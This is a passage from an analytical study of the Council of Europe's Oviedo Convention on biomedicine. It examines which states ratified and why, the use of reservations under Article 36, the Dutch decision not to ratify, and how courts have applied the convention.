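| 1998–1999 | Slovakia, San Marino, Greece, Slovenia, Denmark, Spain | 6 |
| 2000–2004 | Georgia, Romania, Czechia, Portugal, Hungary, Estonia, Cyprus, Lithuania, Moldova, Bulgaria, Croatia, Türkiye, Iceland | 19 |
| 2005–2011 | Norway, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Switzerland (2008), North Macedonia, Finland (2009), Latvia, Montenegro, Serbia, Albania, France (2011) | 29 |
| 2012–2022 | None | 29 |
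| 2023–2025 | Andorra (2023), Armenia (2025) | 31 |

Signing early did not reliably lead to ratifying early. Among the 21 states that signed on the first day, Slovakia took nine months to ratify, Finland more than twelve years and France almost fifteen. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden still have not ratified. Sixteen states signed later, and all but Poland and Ukraine have ratified. Albania signed and ratified on the same day in 2011. A minister can sign at an opening ceremony without having a bill ready, but a government that signs years later has usually decided to ratify.

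After France joined in December 2011, no state ratified the convention for eleven and a half years. The next to ratify were Andorra and Armenia, both small states.

### No parties from outside the organisation

The chart also lists six non-members that could sign: Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States. None has signed, nor has the European Union, which could also join.

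Countries far from Europe do join other Council of Europe treaties, so distance does not explain why countries such as Canada and Japan have not joined the Oviedo Convention. In 2026 alone, Papua New Guinea (May), Seychelles (September) and Kazakhstan (October) joined the Council's Convention on Cybercrime. That treaty helps each member's police obtain electronic evidence from the other members, which a country could not arrange alone. The Oviedo Convention mostly sets duties that a state owes to patients and research subjects on its own territory. Canada or Japan could pass the same rules as ordinary laws, so joining would do little more than show support.

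### Why fewer states accept the protocols

The convention has four additional protocols in force, and states have accepted them much less readily than the main treaty.

| Treaty | Opened | In force | Ratified | Signed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main convention | April 1997 | December 1999 | 31 | 6 |
| Cloning | January 1998 | March 2001 | 24 | 9 |
| Transplantation | January 2002 | May 2006 | 15 | 7 |
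| Biomedical research | January 2005 | September 2007 | 13 | 10 |
| Genetic testing | November 2008 | July 2018 | 6 | 4 |

The chart's rows show six ratifications of the protocol on genetic testing (Slovenia, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, Portugal and Czechia), but its summary line lists five. The protocol took almost ten years to get the five ratifications that brought it into force.

The extra time that older protocols have had to gather parties explains little of the difference in ratifications. About seventeen years after each opened for signature, the cloning protocol had 21 ratifications, the transplantation protocol 15, the research protocol 12 and the genetic testing protocol 6.

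The parliamentary work involved is a better explanation. Sixteen of the 24 parties to the cloning protocol ratified it on the same day as the main convention, presumably because one bill could cover both. A Dutch government bill would also have approved the two together, according to a document of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament. By the time the research protocol opened in 2005, nineteen states had ratified the main convention, and each had to begin a new ratification process for a text that few voters had heard of. Governments often ratified several protocols at once. Bulgaria ratified three on one day in 2006, and Norway did the same in 2015.

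Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because some states passed up an easy chance to ratify. France signed the protocols on transplantation and genetic testing theday it ratified the main convention in 2011, but it has never ratified either. Seven parties to the convention have ratified no protocols: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Denmark, France, San Marino and Serbia. Only Moldova, Montenegro, Portugal and Slovenia have ratified all four.

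A more specific text also gives a state more to disagree with. The main convention has only two articles on organ transplants, while a whole protocol covers the subject, and Switzerland could accept that protocol only with reservations to three of its articles. A planned protocol on involuntary treatment in mental healthcare met opposition before it opened for signature. Mental Health Europe, which had campaigned against the protocol, reported in its statement *CoE’s Parliamentary Assembly opposes harmful protocol on coercion in mental healthcare* (2026) that the Assembly gave a negative opinion on the draft in January 2026.

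Governments are still joining the Council of Europe's convention against trafficking in human organs, which is separate from the Oviedo Convention, so the subject alone does not put them off. Azerbaijan, which never signed the Oviedo Convention, ratified the trafficking treaty in May 2026, and the Netherlands signed it in June. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it in October, although it has never signed the transplantation protocol. States may find it easier to join a treaty against a recognised crime than one that regulates what their own hospitals do.

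The Council of Europe's *Preliminary Draft Agenda/Draft Order of Business* (2026) for the June meeting of the expert committee responsible for the convention proposed a working group to re-examine the protocol on genetic testing, the weakest of the four.

### How the Netherlands decided against ratifying

The Dutch case is unusually well documented because ministers had to explain themselves to parliament several times over seventeen years. The government strongly supported the convention at first. In January 1998 the health minister wrote that the Netherlands attached great importance to it and had therefore signed on the first day, according to *Het kloneren van mensen* (1998), a document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

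The first setback came in April 2000, when the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, recommended not sending the bill approving the convention to parliament in that form. Its main concern was that Dutch judges can apply some treaty provisions directly and must then put them above national law. Article 3 of the convention, for example, requires equitable access to health care. The council thought a judge might read this as a right to every treatment for everyone, and it doubted that a system with waiting lists and limited budgets would comply. It also worried about Article 4 on professional standards, Article 5 on consent, which might obstruct compulsory vaccination, and Article 21, which might prevent payments to research volunteers.

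The Dutch Embryo Act, in force from September 2002, prohibited creating embryos for research but allowed a later government to lift the ban by decree. Article 18 of the Oviedo Convention contains the same prohibition but no way to lift it. A reservation could have let the Netherlands keep this option, but Article 36 allows reservations only when a state signs or ratifies, and only for laws already in force.

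This rule produced a deadlock in 2004. The governing parties had agreed to keep the ban during their term but not to make it permanent. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2004), a letter from the junior health minister, any decision on a reservation would have broken that agreement. A reservation would have kept open the possibility of creating embryos for research, and ratifying without one would have removed it. The cabinet therefore postponed ratification.

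A new coalition revived the plan in 2007, and in 2011 the health minister, Edith Schippers, still hoped to send parliament an approval bill by the end of 2012. By then the government also wanted to allow more medical research on children and on adults who cannot consent, which would conflict with Article 17. The Dutch research law had taken its existing limit on risk from an early draft of the convention (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2015). The final text was looser than that draft, but the planned Dutch reform would have been looser than both.

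In October 2014 a Dutch Supreme Court ruling made the Council of State's warning look more realistic. A non-smokers' group had argued that the Dutch exemption for small cafés broke a World Health Organization treaty that requires its parties to protect people from tobacco smoke. The court agreed, applied the treaty directly and set the exemption aside.

Health minister Schippers announced on 20 March 2015 that the Netherlands would not ratify the convention. Her letter, the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2015), lists five conflicts with Dutch law, on creating embryos, changing the genome, tissue donation, predictive genetic tests and research on people who cannot consent. The government could have entered five reservations, but Schippers thought that ratifying with so many would be a hollow gesture. Reservations also could not protect future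 Dutch laws, and she wanted future parliaments to remain free to respond to new techniques and changing opinions.

Opposition members questioned much of this. The Socialists pointed out that lawyers generally read Article 3 as an instruction that leaves governments wide discretion. The minister, Schippers, replied that the tobacco rule had also seemed to leave them wide discretion. The Socialists also shared the national human rights institute's fear that countries would compete by lowering their standards. Schippers did not, because Dutch law already protected the principles behind the convention, and she concluded that the Tweede Kamer did not need to approve it.

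Later events support her prediction that Dutch views on embryos might change. On 16 December 2025 the lower house voted 90 to 59 to allow scientists to create embryos for research, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Afschaffing van het tijdelijk verbod op het doen ontstaan van embryo's* (2025). The bill was still before the upper house in June 2026, as the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026) shows. If the Netherlands had ratified without a reservation, this bill would breach Article 18.

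### Italy and France

Italy got one step further towards ratification than the Netherlands. Its parliament authorised ratification in March 2001 through Law no. 145, which also gave the government six months to issue decrees adapting national law to the convention. The government did not issue them and has never deposited the instrument of ratification, so Italy remains only a signatory.

Italy may have held back on moral grounds. When it signed the research protocol in October 2005, it declared that it would not allow research without direct benefit to the participants on people unable to consent, or on pregnant or breastfeeding women, according to the Council of Europe chart. German critics had the same complaint about Article 17. But Italy could have ratified and kept its stricter rule. Article 18 was not an obstacle either, because a 2004 Italian law already prohibited creating embryos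 for research. Neglect is at least as likely an explanation. A government can leave an instrument undeposited without holding a vote or giving a reason, and fewer people ask about it as time passes.

France signed the convention on the day it opened for signature and ratified it on 13 December 2011. Its reservation, filed with the Council of Europe the day it ratified, helps explain the timing. The reservation cites a law of August 2004 and an amending law of 7 July 2011, which together let children donate bone marrow cells to more of their relatives than the convention permits. A reservation can protect only law that is already in force, so it made sense for France to finish revising its rules before ratifying. The Netherlands faced the same restriction, but its government expected to keep revising its rules and never found a convenient time to ratify. The French reservation does not explain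 why France did not ratify during the seven years between its two laws.

### How the four explanations fit

The cost view, that states ratify what they already do, predicts that countries with strong courts will wait until their law is settled. France did so, and Switzerland and Andorra probably did too, since each ratified a few years after passing the transplant law that its reservation cites. The Netherlands fits even better, because its government expected judges to enforce the convention, knew where Dutch law conflicted with it, and stayed out. The Dutch papers also provide independent evidence of the hidden burdens that can keep a largely compliant state out, which the Council of State described in 2000, long before the government decided against ratifying.

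The chart cannot show whether early ratifiers such as Slovakia and Georgia already complied with the convention or expected nobody to enforce it. To find out, researchers would have to compare these states' medical laws of the late 1990s with the convention article by article.

The self-binding view predicts that new democracies will join first, and they largely did. Of the 17 states that had ratified by the end of 2003, 11 had been communist until around 1990, and Greece, Portugal and Spain had been dictatorships until the mid-1970s. Overall, 18 of the 21 formerly communist members have ratified, compared with 13 of the other 25.

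But these governments may have had other motives. Many were preparing to join the European Union and wanted to show that they accepted European standards. Some had few laws on embryos or genetic tests, so the convention gave them a ready-made code and required them to repeal little. The convention also has no court where patients can complain, so it was a weak way to bind later governments. The self-binding explanation would be more convincing if ministers had said they feared a later government would reverse their medical laws.

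The Dutch deadlock over ratification in 2004 suggests that governments may also avoid a treaty because it would bind their successors. Ratifying without a reservation would have turned a temporary ban on creating embryos into a lasting one. The governing parties knew this and had agreed not to bind their successors either way.

If moral disagreement explains who ratifies, the most permissive and the most restrictive countries should stay out while those in the middle join. Germany fits that pattern better than the United Kingdom. The Dutch case shows that such disagreement can also exist within one government. Religion alone is a poor predictor. Among countries with strong Catholic traditions, Ireland, Malta and Poland have not ratified, but Portugal, Spain, Slovakia, Lithuania and Croatia have.

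The evidence is weakest for the strategic view. Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden and Belgium have substantial biotechnology industries and are not parties to the convention, but Switzerland, Denmark and France also have such industries and are parties. Dutch ministers cared about the convention's effect on medical progress, but in their letters they discussed patients, legislators and judges and did not mention losing companies to rivals. If governments were waiting for their competitors to accept the same limits, France's ratification should have made it easier for others to follow, but it was followed by the longest period without a new ratification in the convention's history.

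### What a proper statistical test would need

If the 31 ratifications had fallen at random among the 46 members, a gap at least as large as the one between formerly communist members and the rest would occur about 3 times in 100. That figure does not show that communist history caused the gap. It also overstates the evidence that the gap is more than chance, because neighbouring governments copy one another and anyone who looks at the list first can choose the grouping that stands out.

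A better test would follow each state year by year from the time it could sign, as Simmons did for human rights treaties. This method uses the dates as well as the final list, and it can include states that have not ratified yet. It would need at least five measures:

- how far national law was from each important article in 1997, coded by lawyers who do not know which states ratified
- whether national courts apply treaties directly
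- how long the country had been a democracy, and how likely its government was to lose power
- what voters and legislators thought about embryos and about research without consent
- how much the country earned from biotechnology

Researchers would have to measure all of these before ratification, because a country's laws and opinions may change as a result of joining.

Thirty-one ratifications are too few to test so many measures. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each explanatory factor, which would allow only three factors. The factors are also correlated. In the 1990s the newer democracies tended to have smaller biotechnology industries, fewer medical laws and a reason to please the European Union, so a model could not easily separate the effects of these factors.

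Including the protocols would add 58 ratifications, but many came from the same governments on the same days, so they are much weaker evidence than 58 independent decisions. Comparison with treaties on other subjects would help more. McBride counted 213 Council of Europe treaties in 2009, on subjects from extradition to television. If the formerly communist states also ratified those faster than older members did, their record on the Oviedo Convention would reflect a general willingness to join European treaties and be weak evidence of their views on biomedicine.

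## Whether reservations bring states in

Eight of the 31 parties to the Oviedo Convention joined with reservations. On the cost view, a reservation reduces how much a government must change when its law conflicts with part of a treaty. The eight used theirs mostly for small conflicts over transplants. No party has a reservation to the convention's two most contested bans, on heritable genome editing and on creating embryos for research.

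### What Article 36 allows

The Dutch deadlock of 2004 arose because Article 36 of the Council of Europe's convention allows reservations only at signature or ratification, and only for existing law. A reservation must also concern a particular provision, and it can go only as far as "any law then in force" conflicts with that provision. The state must briefly describe the law. General reservations are forbidden. (The AI Convention is stricter and allows only one reservation, for federal states.)

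The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention says that "law" includes more than statutes, so a medical association's binding rules for its members may count. A reservation is too general if nobody can determine its exact meaning and scope. A state cannot escape these conditions by calling its statement an interpretation. The drafters relied here on the 1988 Belilos case, in which the European Court of Human Rights struck out a Swiss declaration to another treaty and held Switzerland to the full obligation.

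Article 36 lets a state keep existing laws that conflict with the convention, but not widen the conflict later. Denmark's reservation, for example, lets a child donate bone marrow to a parent, but it would not cover a later law allowing donations to cousins. Parliament could still make the law stricter at any time. A government that wanted more freedom could leave on three months' notice and try to rejoin with a new reservation. Bolivia did this with a United Nations drug convention to protect coca chewing, but few governments would want the publicity.

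A government that expects to loosen its law therefore has a reason to legislate before it ratifies. The Netherlands tried this. *Advies W13.00.0053/III/K* (2004), a published opinion of the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), records that in 2000 the government planned reservations on changing the genome, creating embryos and removing tissue, and was hurrying to amend Dutch law so that it could make them.

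The council thought the planned reservation on embryos was too narrow because it covered only embryos created specially for research. The drafters of Article 18 had removed the word "solely" from the ban so that it would also apply to clinics that made more embryos than necessary during fertility treatment. A reservation is invalid if it is too broad, but one that is too narrow leaves the state bound by a rule it meant to avoid.

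Some Dutch politicians also doubted that a country should sign a treaty and then pass laws that depart from it. One senator argued that the embryo bill violated the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (Eerste Kamer, *Embryowet*, 2002). Members of a small Protestant party raised a similar objection in 2015. The health minister replied that the new laws did not defeat the purpose of the treaty the Netherlands had signed because, like the treaty, they balanced human dignity against other interests (Tweede Kamer).

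### The reservations

The Council of Europe's November 2025 chart lists reservations by six states. It omits those of France and Andorra, which also concern transplants, although the Dutch minister counted France's in 2015.

| State and year | Article | Convention's rule | National rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye, 1997 | 20 | States may allow tissue removal from people unable to consent, in rare cases | No removal at all |
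| Denmark, 1999 | 10 | People may know any health information collected about them | No access to some register data or to material for statistics and research |
| Denmark, 1999 | 20 | Only a brother or sister may receive the tissue | A parent may too |
| Croatia, 2003 | 20 | Same | A parent may too |
| Norway, 2006 | 20 | Same | A parent or child may too, and in special cases another close relative |
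| Switzerland, 2008 | 6 | A representative, or a person or body named in law, must authorise treatment of adults unable to consent | In some cantons the doctor decides if there is no representative |
| Switzerland, 2008 | 19, 20 | Living donors are a last resort | No such condition |
| Switzerland, 2008 | 20 | Only a brother or sister may receive the tissue | A parent or child may too |
| Armenia, 2025 | 14 | No choosing a child's sex, except to avoid serious hereditary disease | Also allowed if a family has three children of the same sex |

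Türkiye's reservation was probably unnecessary. A party may keep stricter law without one, as the German government pointed out when its doctors asked for reservations, and Article 20 permits states to authorise these donations but does not require them to. The chart records no objection to the Turkish reservation. The reservation changed nothing in practice, though it may have reassured Turkish legislators.

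Switzerland's first reservation was to last only until a revised civil code took effect. Its second affects more patients than the rules on children, because it covers adults who give a kidney to a relative or friend. The convention allows such donations only if no suitable organ from a dead donor is available and no other treatment works comparably well. Switzerland made similar reservations to the transplantation protocol in 2009. It also excluded that protocol's requirement that a living organ donor have a close relationship with the recipient or the approval of an independent body.

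Armenia's reservation appears to be broader than Article 36 allows. Armenian law conflicts with Article 14 only for families with three children of the same sex, but Armenia declared that the article would not apply there to assisted reproduction, which is all the article covers. If the whole reservation is valid, Armenia could later let any couple choose a child's sex, but if it is valid only to the extent of the conflict, Armenia must keep its present limits. The chart, compiled a month after Armenia ratified, lists no objection.

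### Bone marrow from a child to a parent

The Danish reservation shows how small a conflict can be and still matter to a government. Article 20 prohibits taking organs or tissue from people who cannot consent, including young children. It makes an exception for tissue that grows back, such as bone marrow, if five conditions are met:

- no compatible donor who can consent is available
- the recipient is the donor's brother or sister
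- the donation could save the recipient's life
- the donor's representative authorises it in writing and a competent body, such as a court or an ethics committee, approves
- the donor does not object

Suppose a woman in Copenhagen has leukaemia and her eight-year-old son is the only compatible donor. Doctors could take his marrow to treat his sister, but not his mother, even if the boy, his father and a court all agree.

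A Danish law of 1990 allowed a child to donate bone marrow to a parent. Denmark conceded that these cases were very rare, but said that sometimes no other treatment was as good. It also said that marrow regenerates faster in children, that the only risk came from the anaesthetic, and that the child might lose a parent if the treatment were refused. Croatia used the same argument in 2003, saying that saving the parent protected the child's vital interests.

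The explanatory report gives two reasons for the limit. Marrow transplants work only between genetically compatible people, who are often siblings. The drafters also wanted to stop families and doctors from going to extreme lengths to find a donor among distant relatives, when the transplant would probably fail. That is a good reason to exclude cousins but a weak one for excluding parents. A better reason to exclude parents is that a sick parent is usually one of the child's legal representatives, and so has an interest in consenting to the donation. The fourth condition partly deals with this by requiring outside approval.

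Denmark's reservation affects only the second of the five conditions. Without it, the government would have had to repeal a rarely used part of its law and explain why a parent should go without a treatment that a sibling could receive. It might still have done so. Even without Denmark, the convention would have entered into force only one month later, because Spain ratified three weeks after Denmark did.

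In 2015 the Dutch health minister described a reservation to this rule as fairly usual (Eerste Kamer). When so many states exclude the same few words, the negotiators probably set the limit in the wrong place. They nevertheless repeated it in the 2002 transplantation protocol, three years after Denmark's reservation.

### Declarations

The declarations are fewer and mostly concern territory. Denmark left out the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Moldova will apply the convention only in areas its government controls. Italy attached a declaration to the research protocol to keep a stricter national rule on research without direct benefit.

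When the Netherlands signed the cloning protocol in May 1998, it declared that "human being" refers only to a human individual who has been born. Under that definition, the protocol bans the birth of a cloned child but not the making of cloned embryos for research, the issue that later divided the United Nations. Because the protocol leaves the term undefined, the Netherlands could present this as an interpretation. If the text had defined embryos as human beings, the same declaration would have been a reservation. The declaration has had no practical effect because the Netherlands never ratified the protocol.

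### The bans that nobody has reserved against

The lack of reservations to Article 13, which bans heritable genome editing, is unsurprising because few if any states had a law permitting it when they joined. Article 18, which bans creating embryos for research, is a better test of whether reservations bring states in, because some European countries allow the practice.

The United Kingdom had such a law from 1990 and could have made a reservation to Article 18 at any time. Belgium followed on 3 April 2003, when its parliament adopted a law that allowed therapeutic cloning and research on embryos up to 14 days old, under certain conditions, according to *Belgian parliament says 'yes' to therapeutic cloning and research* from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. The definitions in the bill, printed by De Kamer, the lower house, cover both embryos made for research and those left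 over from fertility treatment.

The Belgian law met Article 36's requirement for joining with a reservation to Article 18. It is unconfirmed whether the government passed it for this purpose. The commentary on a Belgian bill did cite the convention, but on a different subject. It referred to Article 13 when distinguishing treatments that affect only the patient from those that change the germ line, and added that a safe germ-line treatment for certain serious hereditary diseases could be ethically defensible (De Kamer). Belgium has had the law for 23 years and has not signed the convention.

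The Netherlands is the only one of the three known to have planned reservations to both bans, and it gave up on ratification. Its unusual conflict was over Article 13, which the health minister thought would prohibit moving the nucleus of one egg into another to avoid passing on mitochondrial disease, a condition that severely disrupts the body's energy supply. Dutch law did not prevent doctors from doing this.

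All three countries stayed out, although a reservation could have protected the embryo laws they already had. This suggests that reservations work poorly for a state that rejects one of a treaty's main rules. Such a state may expect to change its law again, and Article 36 does not protect later changes. It would also have to announce its disagreement with a prominent ban when it joined, which would attract much more attention than staying out. The embryo ban may not be what kept these countries out, however. British ministers gave other reasons, and the Dutch minister told parliament in 2015 that countries such as Belgium and the United Kingdom had never officially explained their decisions.

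### Who makes reservations to other treaties

Research on United Nations human rights treaties shows a similar pattern in which states make reservations. Eric Neumayer's *Qualified Ratification* (2007) found that liberal democracies attached more reservations and similar statements than other states. According to Daniel Hill's *Avoiding Obligation* (2016), governments have most reason to make reservations when a treaty demands more than their current standards and effective domestic courts could enforce it.

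In *Reserving Rights* (2020), Kelebogile Zvobgo, Wayne Sandholtz and Suzie Mulesky coded reservations to the ten core human rights treaties paragraph by paragraph. They found that states were more likely to attach reservations to provisions that impose strong, precise duties and require domestic action. The type of government did not fully explain the pattern.

The Oviedo Convention fits these findings fairly well. The words "brother or sister" are precise, and most of the reserving states excluded them. No state made a reservation to Article 3 on equitable access to health care, although the Dutch Council of State feared it more than most of the convention. Article 3 is so vague that a government can hardly name a law that conflicts with it. Reservations were also more common among older members and democracies. Two of the 18 parties that were formerly communist have one, compared with six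 of the other 13. These numbers are small, and one of the six reservations is Türkiye's, which did not avoid any duty.

Counts of reservations omit governments that object strongly enough to stay out of a treaty, because only states that join can have reservations. The count of zero for Article 18 is therefore a poor measure of how many governments dislike it.

### Do reservations hollow out the treaty?

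The Dutch parliament debated this in 2015, after the health minister, Schippers, had called ratifying with five reservations a hollow gesture. She considered more than two or three very unusual, a limit that Socialist members called arbitrary. They pointed out that the government was planning seven for the UN convention on disability, but Schippers answered that those were interpretive declarations. She had also warned that so many reservations would isolate the Netherlands. When members asked whether staying out would also isolate the country, she replied that nearly 40 per cent of the Council of Europe's members had not ratified.

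The number of reservations a state makes is a poor measure of how much they weaken the convention. Switzerland has three and is still bound by everything the convention requires on embryos, genes and research. The five Dutch reservations would have covered Articles 13, 17 and 18, the most disputed parts of the text. The Netherlands would still have accepted binding rules on consent, privacy and compensation, but its own law already contained most of them.

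The Council of State had made a stronger argument in 2000, that countries most needed common rules on embryo research and changes to the genome because one country's policy could not be effective alone. A reservation about bone marrow affects patients in Denmark but not in France or Greece. A reservation that permits the creation of embryos weakens the treaty for the other parties too, because their scientists can go abroad to do what their own country forbids.

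Defenders of reservations reply that a government that intends to ignore a treaty does not need them. Denmark cited a section of a law on death certificates, post-mortem examinations and transplants, so its officials had evidently compared their statutes closely with the convention. The 23 parties without reservations may comply fully, or may never have checked whether their laws do. This is a fair defence of narrow reservations, but it shows only that a government knew what it was promising, not that hospitals keep the promise. It is also less convincing for Armenia, which excluded more than its law required.

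No one can know how many of the eight states would have stayed out without Article 36. Türkiye gave up nothing by joining and did not need its reservation. France and Switzerland are the most likely to have needed theirs, because they had adopted the rules at stake too recently to want to repeal them.

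## What the Oviedo Convention changes in national law and courts

National courts are almost entirely responsible for enforcing the Oviedo Convention, formally the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997). Article 23 requires each party to provide judicial protection against violations "at short notice", so a patient should be able to stop an unlawful operation, not merely sue after it. Article 24 entitles anyone who suffers "undue damage" from a medical intervention to fair compensation, and Article 25 requires "appropriate sanctions". National law determines the amount of compensation and the severity of the sanctions.

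International supervision is much weaker. Article 30 requires a party to explain how its law carries out the convention only if the Council of Europe's Secretary General asks. Article 29 lets the European Court of Human Rights give non-binding advisory opinions on what the convention means. A party's government can request one, as can the expert committee responsible for the convention, by a two-thirds vote of the parties' representatives. The convention requires no regular reporting and has no inspectors. Above all, a patient cannot complain to an international body that a state has broken it.

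The drafters considered stronger options than Article 29. In 1995 the Parliamentary Assembly proposed a monitoring body connected with the European Court of Human Rights, according to the Court's *Request for an advisory opinion under Article 29* (2021), and an early draft would have let national courts refer questions to the Court during a case. The Court advised against these referrals because it feared that answering them would hamper it if the same dispute later reached it as a human rights complaint. The drafters adopted Article 29 by 25 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions.

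A patient in Lisbon whose surgeon operated without consent can sue in Portugal and, after losing there, complain to the European Court of Human Rights. That complaint can be made only under the European Convention on Human Rights. A patient in London can do the same, although the United Kingdom never signed the Oviedo Convention.

### How the Strasbourg court uses the convention

The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950 and has no article on medical consent or embryos. The European Court of Human Rights handles such cases mainly under Article 8, which protects private and family life, and consults newer treaties to decide what that article requires today. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a trade union case, the Court held that it may consult a treaty even if the state being sued has not ratified it, because the treaty can still help to show what European states have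 in common. The Oviedo Convention can therefore affect states that have not ratified it, but only as an argument about what the 1950 convention means.

*Glass v. United Kingdom* (2004) concerned a severely disabled boy in Portsmouth whose doctors, believing he was dying, gave him diamorphine against his mother's clear objections. He survived. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because the hospital had overridden her without first asking the High Court to decide. It also compared British rules on consent with the Oviedo Convention and found no inconsistency, so the violation lay in the hospital's failure to follow rules that were adequate.

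*Parrillo v. Italy* (2015) concerned five frozen embryos left from fertility treatment. Adelina Parrillo, whose partner had died in 2003, wanted to donate them to research, but an Italian law of 2004 prohibited this. The Court ruled for Italy by 16 votes to 1, finding that European states disagreed about embryo research and so had wide discretion to restrict it. It cited Article 18 of the Oviedo Convention, which bans creating embryos for research, as an example of a European rule that only restrains excesses. The Convention therefore helped Italy, which had signed but never ratified it.

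The Court returned to the convention in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024). Rosa Edlinda Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness, had refused blood transfusions in an advance directive, a document recording a patient's wishes for a time when she cannot express them. In 2018 an ambulance took her to a Madrid hospital with severe bleeding. With incomplete information about her wishes, a duty judge authorised any treatment necessary to save her life, and surgeons gave her transfusions. Article 9 of the Oviedo Convention requires doctors to take earlier wishes into account but not necessarily to follow them. The Court likewise left states free to decide how far advance directives bind doctors. It still found that Spain had violated her rights, because a state that sets up a system of advance directives must ensure that it works effectively.

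The Oviedo Convention probably did not change the result in any of the three cases. It gave the judges a convenient statement of what many European governments accept, but they could have reached the same conclusions from national laws and their own earlier rulings.

### The advisory opinion that the Court refused

Nobody used Article 29 for the convention's first twenty years. Article 7 lets doctors treat a person with a serious mental disorder without consent if the person's health would otherwise suffer serious harm, subject to "protective conditions prescribed by law". In December 2019 the expert committee asked the Court which conditions a state must provide at a minimum, and whether the same ones apply when the purpose is to protect other people. The committee was then drafting the protocol on involuntary treatment that disability organisations opposed, and a ruling could have settled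 part of that dispute.

Twenty-five governments sent comments. Five of them, including Türkiye, which is a party to the Oviedo Convention, argued that the Court had no power to interpret it. Twelve argued that it did have this power, including four that were not parties (Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Ukraine).

On 15 September 2021 the Court decided that it could give opinions under Article 29, but by a majority it refused to give this one. It reasoned that the drafters had known of detailed standards on psychiatric treatment and had deliberately left them out of Article 7 so that each state could set its own conditions. Specifying a minimum would therefore have meant legislating, which the Court thought should be done through a protocol. The Court also reasoned that it must not use an advisory opinion to decide a point that could later come before it in a real case, and patients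 regularly bring cases about involuntary treatment under the European Convention on Human Rights.

The European Court of Human Rights added that every party to the Oviedo Convention is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so its safeguards must at least satisfy the extensive case law on that treaty. Article 7 of the Oviedo Convention therefore gives psychiatric patients little that they did not already have.

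Four of the 17 judges dissented. They thought the Court could answer the questions and objected to treating the Oviedo Convention as an "annex" to the European Convention on Human Rights. Asta (2022), in *The ECtHR's Decision to Dismiss the First Request*, concluded that the advisory power would probably fall back into disuse. That seems right for most of the Oviedo Convention, because its rules on consent and privacy overlap heavily with Article 8 of the European Convention. A question about a more exact provision, such as the ban on heritable genome editing, would more easily count as legal interpretation. But the *Parrillo* case shows that disputes over embryos can also reach the Court as complaints, so it might refuse that question too.

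The protocol, where the Court thought the missing standards belonged, is the one that the Parliamentary Assembly opposed in January 2026.

### A Spanish statute and an Italian judgment

According to *Patients' rights* (Palm, Nys and colleagues, 2020), patients in countries that have ratified the convention can rely directly on its rights if these are unconditional and precise enough. This is not true in Denmark and Norway, where a separate national law is also needed. Elsewhere, the consent rule in Article 5 meets these conditions more easily than Article 3, which is vague.

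Spain comes closest to applying the convention directly. In a 2001 case on informed consent, its Supreme Court said the convention had become domestic law when the government published it, and cited it together with the existing health act. In 2011 the Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a man who had lost the use of his right hand after a heart procedure whose risks nobody had explained to him. The court used the convention to interpret the constitutional right to physical integrity. Spanish law already protected the patient in both cases, so the treaty only reinforced the outcome.

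The effect on Spanish legislation is easier to trace. Spain ratified in 1999, and in 2002 its parliament passed Law 41/2002 on patient autonomy. The preamble discusses the Oviedo Convention at length and explains that the law's provisions on advance directives follow the Convention's approach. A general sentence in Article 9 thus led to a national procedure for advance directives, and in 2024 Pindo Mulla won in Strasbourg because that procedure had not worked in her case.

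Italy never deposited its ratification, yet its courts have used the convention in much the same way. In 2007 the Court of Cassation considered whether a father could stop the tube feeding of his daughter, Eluana Englaro, who had been in a vegetative state since a car accident in 1992. It held that the convention could not override Italian law but should guide judges in interpreting that law, and it allowed feeding to stop if strict conditions were met. A Spanish judge can go further and set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty. This difference matters only when a statute and the convention conflict, which should be rare among states that join if the first explanation of ratification is right.

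### Patients' rights laws in parties and non-parties

Some observers have credited the convention with a wave of legislation. The Cystic Fibrosis Thematic Network, a European medical group, wrote that it had "provoked" intensified activity in many EU countries. The first systematic study of this was *Patient rights in EU Member States after the ratification of the Convention* (2007), by the Belgian health lawyer Herman Nys and colleagues. They examined whether each of the 11 EU states that had ratified by then had met its duty to implement the convention, and whether ratification had influenced its laws and policies on patients' rights.

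Nys and colleagues sorted the 11 states into four categories by whether they already had patients' rights legislation at ratification and how their constitutions treat treaties. Ratification can give patients new rights at once in a country that has no such legislation and whose courts apply treaties directly, but it changes very little in a country that already has a full statute and whose courts do not apply treaties directly. Because the effect depends so much on national law, an average for all parties would mean little.

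The study covered only states that had ratified, so it could not show what would have happened without ratification. *Patients' rights in the European Union*, a presentation updating work by Nys and Goffin, allows a rough comparison. It lists the year of the main law or charter in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, plus Iceland and Norway.

| Main source of patients' rights | 19 parties to the convention | 11 non-parties |
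|---|---|---|
| A dated patients' rights law | 18 | 6 |
| A charter or similar document | 0 | 4 |
| No single law | 1 (Bulgaria) | 1 (Italy) |

Almost all of the gap comes from Austria, Ireland, Malta and the United Kingdom, the four countries that rely on charters. Ireland and the United Kingdom have common law systems, which Simmons found slower to ratify human rights treaties. A preference for judge-made law may also explain why these two have no general statute on patients' rights. If so, their legal tradition accounts for both the missing statute and the failure to ratify, and the statute is not missing because they stayed outside the Convention.

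The dates further weaken the case that the treaty led to these laws. Seven of the 18 parties with such a law passed it before the year in which they ratified. Latvia passed its law and ratified in 2010, and the other ten legislated later. If ratification prompted those ten laws, most should have followed fairly soon, but only Croatia, Cyprus, Romania and Spain acted within three years. Slovenia took ten years and Portugal thirteen. The list also dates some laws by their latest version, such as 2014 for Denmark, which had passed an earlier patients' rights act in 1998, the year before it ratified.

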